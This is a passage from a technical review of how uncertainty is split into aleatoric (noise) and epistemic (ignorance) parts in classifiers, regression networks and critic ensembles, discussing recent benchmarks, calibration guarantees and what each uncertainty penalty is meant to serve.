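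Grünefeld and colleagues instead use variances for each label, which they say avoids all three violations. Variance treats the two shifted cases alike, but it is larger for two extreme models than for an even spread over all models. It therefore satisfies the requirement about complete ignorance only if "complete ignorance" means something other than an even spread.

### Highly correlated estimates on ImageNet

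Concern about the decomposition became much more widespread after Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) published *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*. They reimplemented 19 methods and tested all of them on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in 10 classes, and 18 of them on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. Twelve of the methods produce a distribution over predictions, which the entropy formula can split.

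They then ranked the images by each of the two estimates and compared the orders. For most purposes, the aleatoric and epistemic estimates measured the same thing. Their rank correlation, which is 1 when the orders are identical, ranged from 0.78 to 0.99 on ImageNet, depending on the method. On CIFAR-10, it was at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve methods.

Part of this correlation comes from the images themselves. Ambiguous images are rarer in ImageNet than clear ones, so a model should have higher epistemic uncertainty about them. To estimate how much this contributes, Mucsányi and colleagues took disagreement among human annotators as the true aleatoric uncertainty and found that its correlation with the models' epistemic estimates was at most 0.45. This figure is rough, because errors in the epistemic estimates would tend to lower it, but it is far below 0.78. The models' aleatoric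 and epistemic estimates also come from the same predictions, so they can share errors.

A pair of specialised estimators separated the two kinds of uncertainty much better, with a rank correlation of only 0.15 between their estimates. The Mahalanobis method estimated epistemic uncertainty by measuring how far an image's internal features lie from those of the training images. The entropy of a single ordinary network's prediction served as the estimate of aleatoric uncertainty. The Mahalanobis method was also the best at detecting corrupted images, but the comparison was unfair because the method was tuned on corruptions of the same kind and strength as those in the test. Its advantage disappeared with stronger corruptions.

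A fixed weight-norm penalty is the same for every action, so it cannot vary with the ensemble's spread. Low correlation between the two is therefore not enough to show that the penalty measures noise.

A high correlation between the two estimates doesn't prove that a decomposition has failed. *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (de Jong, Sburlea et al., 2024) proves that if the true uncertainties are correlated, good estimates of them must be too. For example, if every action is tried n times, the variance of each estimated mean is σ²/n, so perfect estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty would rank the actions identically, with a rank correlation of 1.

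### Changing one uncertainty at a time

De Jong and colleagues therefore change one uncertainty while trying to hold the other fixed. In one experiment they train the same classifier on between 1 and 100 per cent of the data, which changes epistemic uncertainty. In the other they randomly swap between 0 and 100 per cent of the training labels, which changes aleatoric uncertainty. They look for two properties:

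- Consistency means that each estimate follows the uncertainty it is supposed to measure.
- Orthogonality means that an estimate doesn't follow the other uncertainty when the two are unrelated.

Consistency alone is too weak a test. An estimate of total uncertainty would rise in both experiments, so it could pass as either kind.

They combine the results into the Uncertainty Disentanglement Error:

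UDE = ¼ ( |ρ(uₐ, Uₐ) − 1| + |ρ(uₑ, Uₑ) − 1| + |ρ(uₐ, Uₑ)| + |ρ(uₑ, Uₐ)| ).

Here uₐ and uₑ are the aleatoric and epistemic estimates, Uₐ and Uₑ are the true uncertainties, and ρ is the Pearson correlation. The true uncertainties can't be observed, so each experiment uses the drop in the classifier's accuracy as a proxy. A perfect separation scores 0. A method that reported total uncertainty as both estimates could score 0.5, with perfect consistency but no orthogonality.

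The tests covered four ways of producing varied predictions, including ensembles and dropout, on two sets of images, a table of wine measurements and recordings of brain activity. Most methods that used the entropy split were consistent, but none was fully orthogonal. Their scores, averaged over the four datasets, ranged from 0.36 to 0.46, where lower is better. Splitting the variance of the network's raw outputs instead gave worse scores, from 0.51 to 0.73.

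A February 2026 revision of the paper also compares networks trained from scratch with pretrained ones, which had already learned from other images. For ensembles with the entropy split, the sizes of the correlations were:

| Correlation | Ideal | CIFAR-10, from scratch | CIFAR-10, pretrained | ImageNet, from scratch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aleatoric estimate, noise varies | 1 | 0.927 | 0.975 | 0.999 |
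| Epistemic estimate, data vary | 1 | 0.958 | 0.734 | 0.974 |
| Aleatoric estimate, data vary | 0 | 0.902 | 0.904 | 0.947 |
| Epistemic estimate, noise varies | 0 | 0.312 | 0.985 | 0.015 |
| UDE | 0 | 0.332 | 0.545 | 0.248 |

In the ImageNet ensemble, the epistemic estimate behaved almost ideally, but the aleatoric estimate wrongly shifted when only the amount of data changed. On CIFAR-10, the aleatoric estimate rose with more data in networks trained from scratch and fell in pretrained ones. It probably rose because a network can memorise a small dataset and become overconfident, so it predicts too little noise.

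These scores are also averages over whole datasets. De Jong and colleagues warn that a good score doesn't guarantee a correct split for any individual input, which matters because a penalty has to work for individual actions.

### A perfect critic ensemble would fail this test

The ideal of zero for the epistemic estimate when noise varies suits mutual information but not the variance of a value estimate. An approximation in Toure and Stephens (2026), *Not Just How Much, But Where*, helps to show why. When the models' predictions are close together,

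I ≈ ½ Σ Var(pₖ) / p̄ₖ,

where Var(pₖ) is the variance of label k's probability across models. After n tries of an action with two possible payouts, the variance of an estimated probability p is about p(1 − p)/n. Putting this into the formula gives

I ≈ 1/(2n).

The noise cancels out of the mutual information, which after 1,000 tries is about 0.0005 whether the action pays 20 half the time or 99 per cent of the time. The variance of the estimated mean payout is 0.1 in the first case and 0.004 in the second, and both numbers are correct.

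The ImageNet results are consistent with this. De Jong and colleagues found that the variance between models had a correlation of 0.635 with label noise, compared with 0.015 for mutual information computed from the same models. Some of the higher correlation may be contamination, but some is expected even when the variance is correct.

A perfect ensemble of critics could score about 0.25 on the unchanged UDE, because its spread correctly grows with noise and the UDE counts that growth as an error. A fair test for critics would compare the spread with σ²/n at each noise level, rather than with a flat line.

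### Pretraining and shared features

The difference between the correlations of 0.985 and 0.312 suggests that pretraining makes the epistemic estimate follow noise, but the two ensembles also differed in other ways. The pretrained ensemble had three large networks that all started from the same weights, while the one trained from scratch had ten small networks with different starting weights. The pretrained networks also disagreed very little overall. Correlation doesn't depend on scale, so an epistemic estimate that barely varies can still have a correlation of 0.985 if its small variations line up with the noise.

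Toure and Stephens use a measure that accounts for how much the estimates change. They replace 10 to 50 per cent of the training labels at random and divide the percentage change in the epistemic estimate by the percentage change in the aleatoric one. A ratio of 0 means that the noise does not change the epistemic estimate, and a ratio of 1 means that both estimates change by the same percentage.

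Toure and Stephens tested Bayesian networks, which learn a distribution over their weights instead of a single value for each weight. When they trained the whole network on CIFAR-10, the ratio for mutual information was at most 0.04. When they froze a pretrained network and trained only a Bayesian final part, the ratio was between 0.74 and 1.83. The finding about pretraining therefore holds with a different method and measure, although the architectures again differed. They suggest that the high correlations in Mucsányi and colleagues' benchmark, which also used pretrained networks, may result as much from the training as from the formula.

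The warning applies less to critics, which designers usually train from scratch, than to ensembles built on a shared pretrained network, like the reward models in *RewardUQ*.

### Pairs of values that cannot occur

Small ensembles of classifiers have a further limitation, which comes from how entropy is calculated, not from training. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) shows that some combinations of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are impossible when the number of members N is finite.

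The simplest case is an ensemble with two members and two labels. If the aleatoric estimate is zero, each member must assign probability 1 to one label. The epistemic estimate is then zero if both members favor the same label and log 2 if they favor different ones. With more members, the epistemic estimate can take more values when the aleatoric estimate is zero, but there are still gaps between those values.

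To find the edge of a gap, let N − 1 members be certain of one label, and let the last member give another label a probability of s. The aleatoric estimate is then that one member's entropy divided by N. Since the entropy of a choice between two labels is at most log 2, the edge never goes beyond an aleatoric uncertainty of

log(2)/N,

which is about 0.14 for five members and 0.07 for ten. Christensen and colleagues prove that this arrangement marks the edge when there are two labels. For more labels it is a conjecture that their simulations support.

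The edge also caps the share of total uncertainty that an ensemble can attribute to ignorance. For two labels, the highest possible shares are:

| Average probability of the less likely label | 5 members | 10 members |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 57% | 100% |
| 0.02 | 34% | 49% |
| 0.0002 | 17% | 24% |

When the ensemble as a whole is very confident, most of the remaining uncertainty has to count as aleatoric, even if only one member is uncertain.

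Christensen and colleagues trained networks with 4 million to 41 million weights on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Larger networks were more confident, and the epistemic share of their total uncertainty fell to about 20 per cent in the largest. Adding ensemble members raised the share. They say their explanation accounts for only part of the fall. They also held back some classes during training and used each estimate to detect them. The aleatoric estimate was often the better detector, although the epistemic estimate is the one that is supposed to identify unfamiliar inputs.

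This limit doesn't apply to ordinary critics or to quantile critics. Two critics can predict fixed returns of 10 and 10.1, or of 10 and 15, so they can disagree by any amount without predicting any noise. A version of the limit does apply to critics that predict categorical distributions, where an ensemble member that predicts no noise must put all its probability on one of the listed returns.

### Larger networks that disagree less

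Researchers had reported shrinking disagreement before Christensen and colleagues offered their explanation. According to Christensen and colleagues, Fellaji and Pennerath described an "epistemic uncertainty hole" in 2024, in which epistemic estimates became small as networks grew, even with little training data. The estimates should grow instead, because a larger network has more ways to fit the same few examples.

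Kirsch proposed in 2025 that a large network may behave like an average of many smaller networks inside it, a mechanism he called implicit ensembling. Such an average would vary less than the smaller networks do individually. He supported the proposal with experiments on wider networks and on ensembles whose members were themselves ensembles.

The smaller disagreement is misleading if the networks share errors, because averaging doesn't remove those. Suppose each small network's estimate has an independent error with variance 1 and a shared error with variance 1. The variance across an ensemble of small networks is then 1, while the true error variance is 2. If each large network averages 100 small ones, the variance across the ensemble falls to 0.01, but the true error variance only falls to 1.01. The estimates have improved, but the ensemble now understates their error variance by a factor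 of about 100 instead of 2.

Unlike the impossible pairs, this mechanism doesn't depend on entropy, so it could affect critics too. It would be consistent with the near-zero disagreement that Ghasemipour and colleagues saw in some very wide critics. It might also explain why BRO's bonus for disagreement stopped helping with a much larger critic, although the bonus may have been less necessary for exploration with that critic.

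### Questions with several right answers

A test with too little noise can also make an estimator look better than it is. This is common with language models, because benchmarks often use questions with a single correct answer. If there is almost no real ambiguity, nearly all uncertainty is epistemic, so an estimate of total uncertainty will look like a good estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

In 2025, Tomov and colleagues tested existing estimators on truly ambiguous questions. According to a summary by Grünefeld and colleagues, the estimators fell to near-random performance once aleatoric uncertainty was more than trivial.

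The results of Grünefeld and colleagues' own estimator depended on the benchmark. The estimator measures how strongly a language model's prediction would respond to small changes in its weights. They used its estimates to predict which answers were correct. The score is how often a wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty than a right one, so 0.5 is chance. On TruthfulQA, where several answers may seem plausible, the combined aleatoric and epistemic estimate scored 0.63, the best average of the methods compared. On TriviaQA, which tests recall of facts, it was close to chance.

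### Regression, the closest case to value learning

A regression network, like a critic, predicts a number, and researchers normally split its uncertainty using the law of total variance. *A Deeper Look into Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2022) is an early comparison that covers both regression and classification. Of the methods it tested, ensembles best separated aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty, but the two estimates still affected each other. Far from the training data, some regression networks predicted a constant amount of noise.

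One way for the estimates to interact is through the loss. A network that predicts both a mean μ and a noise variance σ² usually learns by maximum likelihood, which pulls the mean towards an observation y with a force of

(y − μ)/σ².

If the network predicts a noise variance of 100 for an input, the gradient on its predicted mean is a hundredth of what it would be at a variance of 1. Ensemble members that overestimate noise will therefore correct their means slowly, and their disagreement may persist. *A Deeper Look* found that β-NLL, a modified loss that reduces this effect, improved both the aleatoric and epistemic estimates. Critics with an extra output for noise may have this problem, unlike critics trained on a plain squared error.

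Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) ran the most thorough regression test in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*. They kept the inputs of 13 real datasets but generated the outputs from random functions with known noise. Because they knew how the functions were drawn, they could compute what an ideal learner would still not know after seeing the training data. They tested 17 methods on 312 tasks, which combined the 13 datasets with three kinds of random function, four patterns of noise and two patterns of data coverage.

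Their definition of epistemic uncertainty includes a term that ensembles leave out. For squared error, it is

the variance of the ideal learner's beliefs + (the ideal learner's mean − the actual prediction)².

The squared term penalizes a prediction that is wrong given the available data. The earlier corridor critics all predicted 6.7 for a position worth 0. With plenty of data, the variance term and the ensemble's spread are both zero for these critics, but the squared term is about 44.

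Wizgall and colleagues scored each method by the rank correlation between its estimates and the true values. The scores ranged from 0.16 to 0.69 for epistemic uncertainty and from 0.42 to 0.86 for aleatoric. Every method's epistemic estimate followed the variance term more closely than the full definition, so the methods were missing errors like those the corridor critics make. Rank correlations also don't measure scale, so an estimate that is ten times too large everywhere would score just as well, even though it would make the penalty ten times too large.

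Entanglement was milder than the ImageNet results would suggest. The true variance term and the true noise had a rank correlation of 0.42, so some correlation between the estimates was correct. For four of the methods, the results were:

| Method | Correlation between its two estimates | Excess over the true correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ensemble of networks | 0.36 | −0.07 |
| Dropout | 0.50 | +0.08 |
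| Evidential network | 0.57 | +0.15 |
| Evidential boosted trees | 1.00 | +0.58 |

By this measure, the ensemble's estimates were slightly less correlated than they should have been. Including the squared term in the ground truth changes the ensemble's excess correlation to +0.10. Changing only how each network in the ensemble encoded its mean and noise also raised the correlation between the ensemble's estimates from 0.36 to 0.53.

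This is the most encouraging evidence so far for using ensembles in critic networks, but it comes from networks trained on fixed observations rather than Bellman targets.

Wizgall and colleagues also checked whether detecting unfamiliar inputs is a good substitute for a direct test. They trained the methods on white wines and used the epistemic estimates to pick out red ones. Across all the wines, the methods ranked in nearly the same order as in the main benchmark. When they compared only red and white wines at similar distances from the training data, the ranking changed completely. Ensembles did best, while the two strongest methods in the main benchmark were barely better than chance. Success at spotting one kind of unfamiliar input is therefore weak evidence that a method's epistemic estimates are accurate. This result also weakens the case for the Mahalanobis half of the specialised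 pair.

They also retrained eight kinds of network with spectral normalisation, and again with strong weight decay, a weight-norm penalty, to check whether any regularisation would have the same effect. Spectral normalisation helped the networks keep different inputs apart in their features, while weight decay barely did. For the four methods that estimate epistemic uncertainty from a single network's features, spectral normalisation raised the correlation between estimated and true epistemic uncertainty by 0.10 to 0.11, and weight decay produced at most half of that gain. For ensembles and dropout, which rely on disagreement between predictions, spectral normalisation did not change the quality of the epistemic estimates.

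## Conditions under which a decomposition can be trusted

Wizgall and colleagues could score uncertainty estimates against the truth because they had generated the outputs themselves. With ordinary data nobody knows the true noise, so a designer needs another reason to trust a split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Recent work offers a form of calibration with a guarantee, and a way to train each estimate towards its own target. A competing proposal drops the two-way split and starts from the decision the uncertainty affects.

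### Calibrating a mixture of predictions

A classifier is calibrated in the ordinary sense if half of the inputs for which it predicts a 50 per cent chance turn out to be positive. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that predicts from an X-ray whether a bone will need a cast. Its 50 per cent predictions could be calibrated because every bone in those scans has a true 50 per cent chance of needing one, in which case the uncertainty is all aleatoric. They could also be calibrated because half of the scans clearly call for a cast, half clearly don't, and the model can't tell them apart, in which case the uncertainty is all epistemic.

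Higher-order calibration is a stricter condition for models that predict a mixture of probabilities, as an ensemble does. A model is higher-order calibrated if each mixture it predicts matches the distribution of true probabilities among the inputs that receive that prediction. For the X-rays, the correct mixture puts all its weight on 0.5 in the first case, and half on 0 and half on 1 in the second.

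The aleatoric estimate is the average entropy over the predicted mixture, so if that mixture matches the true one, the estimate equals the true aleatoric uncertainty averaged over the group. The epistemic estimate then equals the spread of the true probabilities around the group's average. Neither guarantee requires assumptions about the data distribution.

Checking the condition takes more than one label per input. With a single label, half the scans are positive in both cases. With independent labels from two doctors, the cases look different:

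| Labels from two doctors | Every scan is a coin flip | Two certain groups |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both say no cast | 25% | 50% |
| They disagree | 50% | 0% |
| Both say cast | 25% | 50% |

If an input's true probability is p, two labels for it disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). Doubling the rate of disagreement therefore gives the average of 4p(1 − p), a measure of noise called Brier entropy, so two labels per input are enough to estimate it. Estimating ordinary entropy takes more labels. Under the guarantee Ahdritz and colleagues prove, each tenfold cut in the error takes roughly 24 times as many labels per input.

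They tested the method on images with at least 50 human labels each. They sorted the images into 100 groups by an ordinary network's predicted class and confidence, then replaced its prediction in each group with the mixture of labels found in a calibration set. The aleatoric estimates became more accurate as the number of labels per image grew, and using more than two labels improved them significantly.

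The guarantee from higher-order calibration holds only on average over a group, and the groups can be large. A model that predicts the same mixture for every input can be perfectly higher-order calibrated. If half the actions in a group have coin-flip outcomes with a variance of 100 and the rest have no noise, a calibrated agent may assign a noise variance of 50 to all of them. A penalty based on that estimate would be too small for the noisy actions and too large for the noiseless ones.

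### Two returns from the same state and action

For a value function, the equivalent of a second doctor is a second independent return from the same state and action, under the same policy. Ahdritz and colleagues deal with discrete labels, but the idea carries over to variances. Let z₁ and z₂ be the two returns, Q the true value and Q̂ the critic's estimate, fixed in advance. Then

E[½(z₁ − z₂)²] = Var(Z)

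E[(z₁ − Q̂)(z₂ − Q̂)] = (Q − Q̂)².

The first formula gives the noise and the second gives the critic's squared error. The noise drops out of the second formula because the two returns have independent noise.

Suppose a critic gives 10 for every action in a group. The actions might all be fair coins that pay 0 or 20, or half might always pay 0 and half always pay 20:

| Average over the group | All coins | Half pay 0, half pay 20 |
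| --- | --- | --- |
| (z₁ − Q̂)², from one return | 100 | 100 |
| ½(z₁ − z₂)² | 100 | 0 |
| (z₁ − Q̂)(z₂ − Q̂) | 0 | 100 |

The last row also detects errors that every critic shares. For the corridor critics, whose spread was zero, pairs of returns would reveal an average squared error of about 22. The product from a single pair can be far off, or even negative, so the agent has to average over many pairs.

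A simulator that can return to an earlier state can supply these pairs, as it does for Zhou and colleagues' double-sampling penalty. A logged dataset with continuous states rarely contains the same state twice. Nearby states are a poor substitute, because if one state always gives a reward of 0 and its neighbour always gives 20, they look the same as a single state that gives 0 or 20 at random. Ahdritz and colleagues acknowledge the same limit for health outcomes, which occur once per patient, and argue that it is inherent to the task.

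Even with a simulator, the split between noise and critic error depends on what the reset holds fixed. In the example of the coin whose result a hidden lamp reveals, if the reset restores both the lamp and the coin, the two returns agree and the variation counts as error in the critic. If the simulator flips the coin again, the variation counts as noise, which is correct for an agent that can't see the lamp. Similarly, the split in a bus simulation depends on whether the reset restores the day's traffic.

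Pairs of Bellman targets are easier to obtain than pairs of full returns but less informative. Both targets in a pair use the same target network, so they share any error in its estimate of later values. The product then measures how far the critic is from its expected target, which may be wrong.

### Bias that looks like noise

Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete*, argue that bias distorts both halves of the usual split. Bias is the gap between the truth and the average prediction over possible datasets and training runs. It arises when a model can't represent the truth, but regularisation also causes it in networks that could. Ensemble spread leaves it out. If a network predicts both a mean f̂ and a noise variance, the bias ends up in the noise, because the learned variance settles near

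σ² + (f − f̂)²,

where f is the true mean and σ² the true noise variance.

A penalty on the weights can make estimation error look like aleatoric noise. Suppose an action always gives a return of 10 and the agent has tried it four times. Ridge regression with λ = 4 shrinks the estimate to 40/8 = 5. Every critic trained this way on the four returns estimates 5, so the ensemble's spread is zero. A separate noise output, with no penalty of its own, learns a variance of 25 for an action that has no noise. If the agent subtracts the corresponding standard deviation, the value drops from 5 to 0, so shrinkage has lowered it twice, by 5 directly and by another 5 as apparent noise. After 96 tries, the estimate is 9.6 and the false variance is 0.16, so this "aleatoric" estimate falls with more data.

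Jiménez and colleagues show the effect with an ensemble of networks on artificial data. On one side of the input range, the true function oscillates rapidly and the data contain almost no noise. The regularised networks missed these oscillations and predicted far too much noise. Their predictions hardly differed, even though their errors were largest in this region.

### What a calibrated spread can tell an agent

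Hoarau (2026) argues in *Can We Trust Our Models?* that the spread of an ensemble's predictions can still be trusted if the ensemble is what he calls epistemically calibrated. For a yes-or-no label, this means that among all inputs that receive the same set of predictions from the ensemble's members, the share of positive labels equals the average of those predictions, whatever the set.

This is equivalent to a statement about spread. If r is the share of positives in a group, then

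average of (member's prediction − r)² = variance between members + (average prediction − r)².

The ensemble members' mean squared distance from the true share of positives equals their variance if and only if their average prediction is right. Suppose two members predict 0.4 and 0.8, so their variance is 0.04. If 60 per cent of the group is positive, their mean squared distance is also 0.04. If 90 per cent is positive, it is 0.13, and the variance understates it.

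Hoarau then proves that in an epistemically calibrated ensemble, the spread of the members' predictions carries no information about the label beyond what the average prediction provides, so it cannot encode bias. He presents this as complementary to the bias argument. Jiménez and colleagues measure bias at each input, while his condition concerns averages over inputs that receive the same predictions.

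That difference makes the condition quite weak. An ensemble whose members all predict 0.5 satisfies it for both kinds of X-ray. So does an ensemble whose members predict 0 and 1, although it attributes all the uncertainty to ignorance. The condition needs only one label per input, which isn't enough to distinguish the two cases. Meeting the condition shows that the average predictions are reliable, but doesn't check the split between noise and ignorance.

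For narrow groups, his measure of miscalibration reduces to the squared gap between the average prediction and the true share. On CIFAR-10, turned into ten yes-or-no tasks, it was about 0.01 or less for network ensembles and dropout, and about 0.04 for random forests, which average many decision trees. The typical gap was therefore about 0.1 or less for the first two methods and about 0.2 for random forests.

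For critics, the theorem's condition is that, among actions with the same set of estimates, the average true value equals the critics' mean. A pessimistic agent that subtracts the spread to cancel overestimation relies on this condition failing, because the correction helps only if widely spread estimates are too high on average. The condition can easily fail for actions an actor picks because the critics rate them highly, even if it holds for recorded actions.

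### Training the two estimates separately

In *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models*, Mukherjee, Kloft and colleagues (2026) use two small networks with no shared parameters, on top of a frozen language model, to keep the two uncertainty estimates from sharing errors. One network estimates epistemic uncertainty by predicting the size of the model's errors, and the other estimates aleatoric uncertainty by predicting how much human annotators disagree. They measured the gradients and confirmed that neither network's training loss affects the other's weights.

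On five text benchmarks, the rank correlation between the two estimates fell from 0.75–0.84 for standard methods to 0.05–0.08. To validate the epistemic estimate, they compared it with whether each prediction was wrong. They compared the aleatoric estimate with annotator disagreement or, on two sets of questions, with how often each valid answer appears near the question's keywords in Wikipedia. But the runs behind these figures also included a term in the loss that directly penalises correlation between the estimates. On a set of restaurant reviews, the correlations with and without that term were:

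| Method | Between the two estimates | Epistemic with errors | Aleatoric with disagreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary ensemble | 0.79 | 0.28 | 0.41 |
| Separated, with the term | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.74 |
| Separated, without the term | 0.12 to 0.23 | 0.00 to 0.03 | 0.34 to 0.37 |

Without the term, the estimates were still nearly uncorrelated, but the epistemic one was useless for finding errors. Accuracy in those runs was also about 59 per cent instead of 82, so other settings probably differed and the comparison isn't clean. On one set of questions, removing both the term and a constraint that gives the two networks different features raised the correlation between the estimates from 0.07 to 0.85. It also raised the aleatoric estimate's correlation with true ambiguity from 0.45 to 0.91, so forcing the estimates apart seems to have made the aleatoric one much worse.

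The epistemic target is also flawed, because a network trained to predict raw errors will learn to predict those caused by noise as well as those caused by ignorance. Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* by using disagreement within an ensemble as the epistemic estimate and training the aleatoric estimate separately. On the restaurant reviews, with the smallest language model, the correlations were 0.25 with errors and 0.74 with disagreement.

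Pairs of independent returns, z₁ and z₂, from the same state and action would give value functions better targets. One network could learn to predict ½(z₁ − z₂)², which on average equals the variance of the noise, and another could learn to predict (z₁ − Q̂)(z₂ − Q̂), which on average equals the squared error of Q̂. A weight norm and an ensemble's spread have no such targets, and an agent usually computes both from the same critics, so having different formulas doesn't make them separate estimates of noise and error.

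### Starting from the decision

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* proposes replacing the two-way split. It defines uncertainty as the lowest expected loss an agent can achieve given its current beliefs. This is the variance when the agent predicts a number under squared error, and the entropy when it predicts probabilities under logarithmic loss. The value of more data is then the expected drop in this uncertainty after a given number of new observations.

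Uncertainty can still be split into reducible and irreducible parts in the limit of unlimited data, but the split depends on the loss, the learning method and how the agent collects data. The paper recommends giving the split less emphasis in practice because no agent has unlimited data. If an agent is equally unsure of the values of a low-noise action and a high-noise one, unlimited data would remove all of that uncertainty for both, but a few more tries will remove much more of it for the low-noise action.

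The loss matters as much as the amount of data. Suppose one action is worth either 5 or 15, with equal probability, and another is known to be worth 9. An agent maximizing average reward picks the first and expects 10. If it could learn the first action's true value beforehand, it would get 15 half the time and 9 otherwise, an average of 12, so the information is worth 2. If the known action were worth 20, the information would be worth nothing, although the epistemic variance would still be 25.

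This agent has no reason to subtract a penalty. If it subtracted one standard deviation, the first action would score 5, so the agent would choose the action worth 9 and lose 1 on average. For a single choice, when nothing learned can be used later, a penalty is justified only if the estimates are too high on average or the user dislikes variable outcomes.

### The case for keeping the split

The best argument for separating the two kinds of uncertainty is that they call for different responses, and a single number can't indicate which one is needed. Mukherjee, Kloft and colleagues sort questions into four groups. If both estimates are low, the system accepts the answer. If only the epistemic estimate is high, it collects more data, and if only the aleatoric estimate is high, it asks a person. If both are high, it abstains. A standard method put 79 per cent of the questions into the groups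 where both estimates are low or both are high, while their separated estimates put roughly a quarter into each group. With the separated estimates, accuracy was 83 per cent in the group for human review and 66 per cent in the group for more data. The standard method had a similar gap, 79 against 61, so the improvement was mainly that more questions fell into these two groups. These accuracies don't show that more data would help the questions marked for it.

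*Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (Vashurin, Seleznyov et al., 2026) extends the argument to three terms. A language model asked "Who won the race?" may be uncertain because it doesn't know which race the user means. Specification uncertainty is the expected gain from finding out which one. Asking the user reduces this term, and improving the model reduces the epistemic term. Only abstaining avoids the residual aleatoric term. In the hidden lamp example, the coin's whole variance is specification uncertainty for an agent that can't see the lamp, whereas an ordinary coin's whole variance is residual.

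One experiment tested whether specification uncertainty identifies incomplete questions, using a score where 0.5 is chance. On naturally ambiguous questions, it scored 0.60 to 0.67, while the standard aleatoric and epistemic estimates scored below 0.55. On deliberately damaged questions, it scored 0.77 to 0.79, only slightly better than the standard aleatoric estimate at 0.74 to 0.77.

The reply gives persuasive reasons for keeping separate terms, but not for having two in particular. Vashurin and colleagues define specification uncertainty as an expected reduction in loss, much as the decision-based proposal would. A separate term is useful when the agent can take a separate action to reduce the uncertainty it measures.

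### What decision does each charge serve?

The same question can be asked of penalties on value estimates, and it leads to different measurements:

| Purpose of the penalty | What it should measure | How to check it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Avoid variable payouts | Spread of the return | Repeated returns from the same state and action |
| Avoid values that may be badly wrong | Size of the critics' error | Products of paired gaps, as above |
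| Cancel overestimation | Average error, with its sign, for chosen actions | Returns from the actor's own choices |
| Guard against a changed environment | Loss of return under the expected changes | Trials under those changes |

An ensemble's spread could serve the second purpose, but it could serve the third only if it happens to correlate with overestimation. The two purposes can require penalties of very different sizes. If the critics' errors are large but average out to zero, the second purpose requires a large penalty and the third requires none.

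Of the four purposes, a weight norm comes closest to serving the fourth, provided the radius reflects changes the designer expects. But in a task that never ends, a norm with a fixed coefficient doesn't affect the choice between actions, so it serves none of them.

An agent can have good reason to use two penalties, as with the currency trader who objects only to unfamiliar trades. A user who will receive a single payout and dislikes variation from any source needs only one penalty, based on the total variance.
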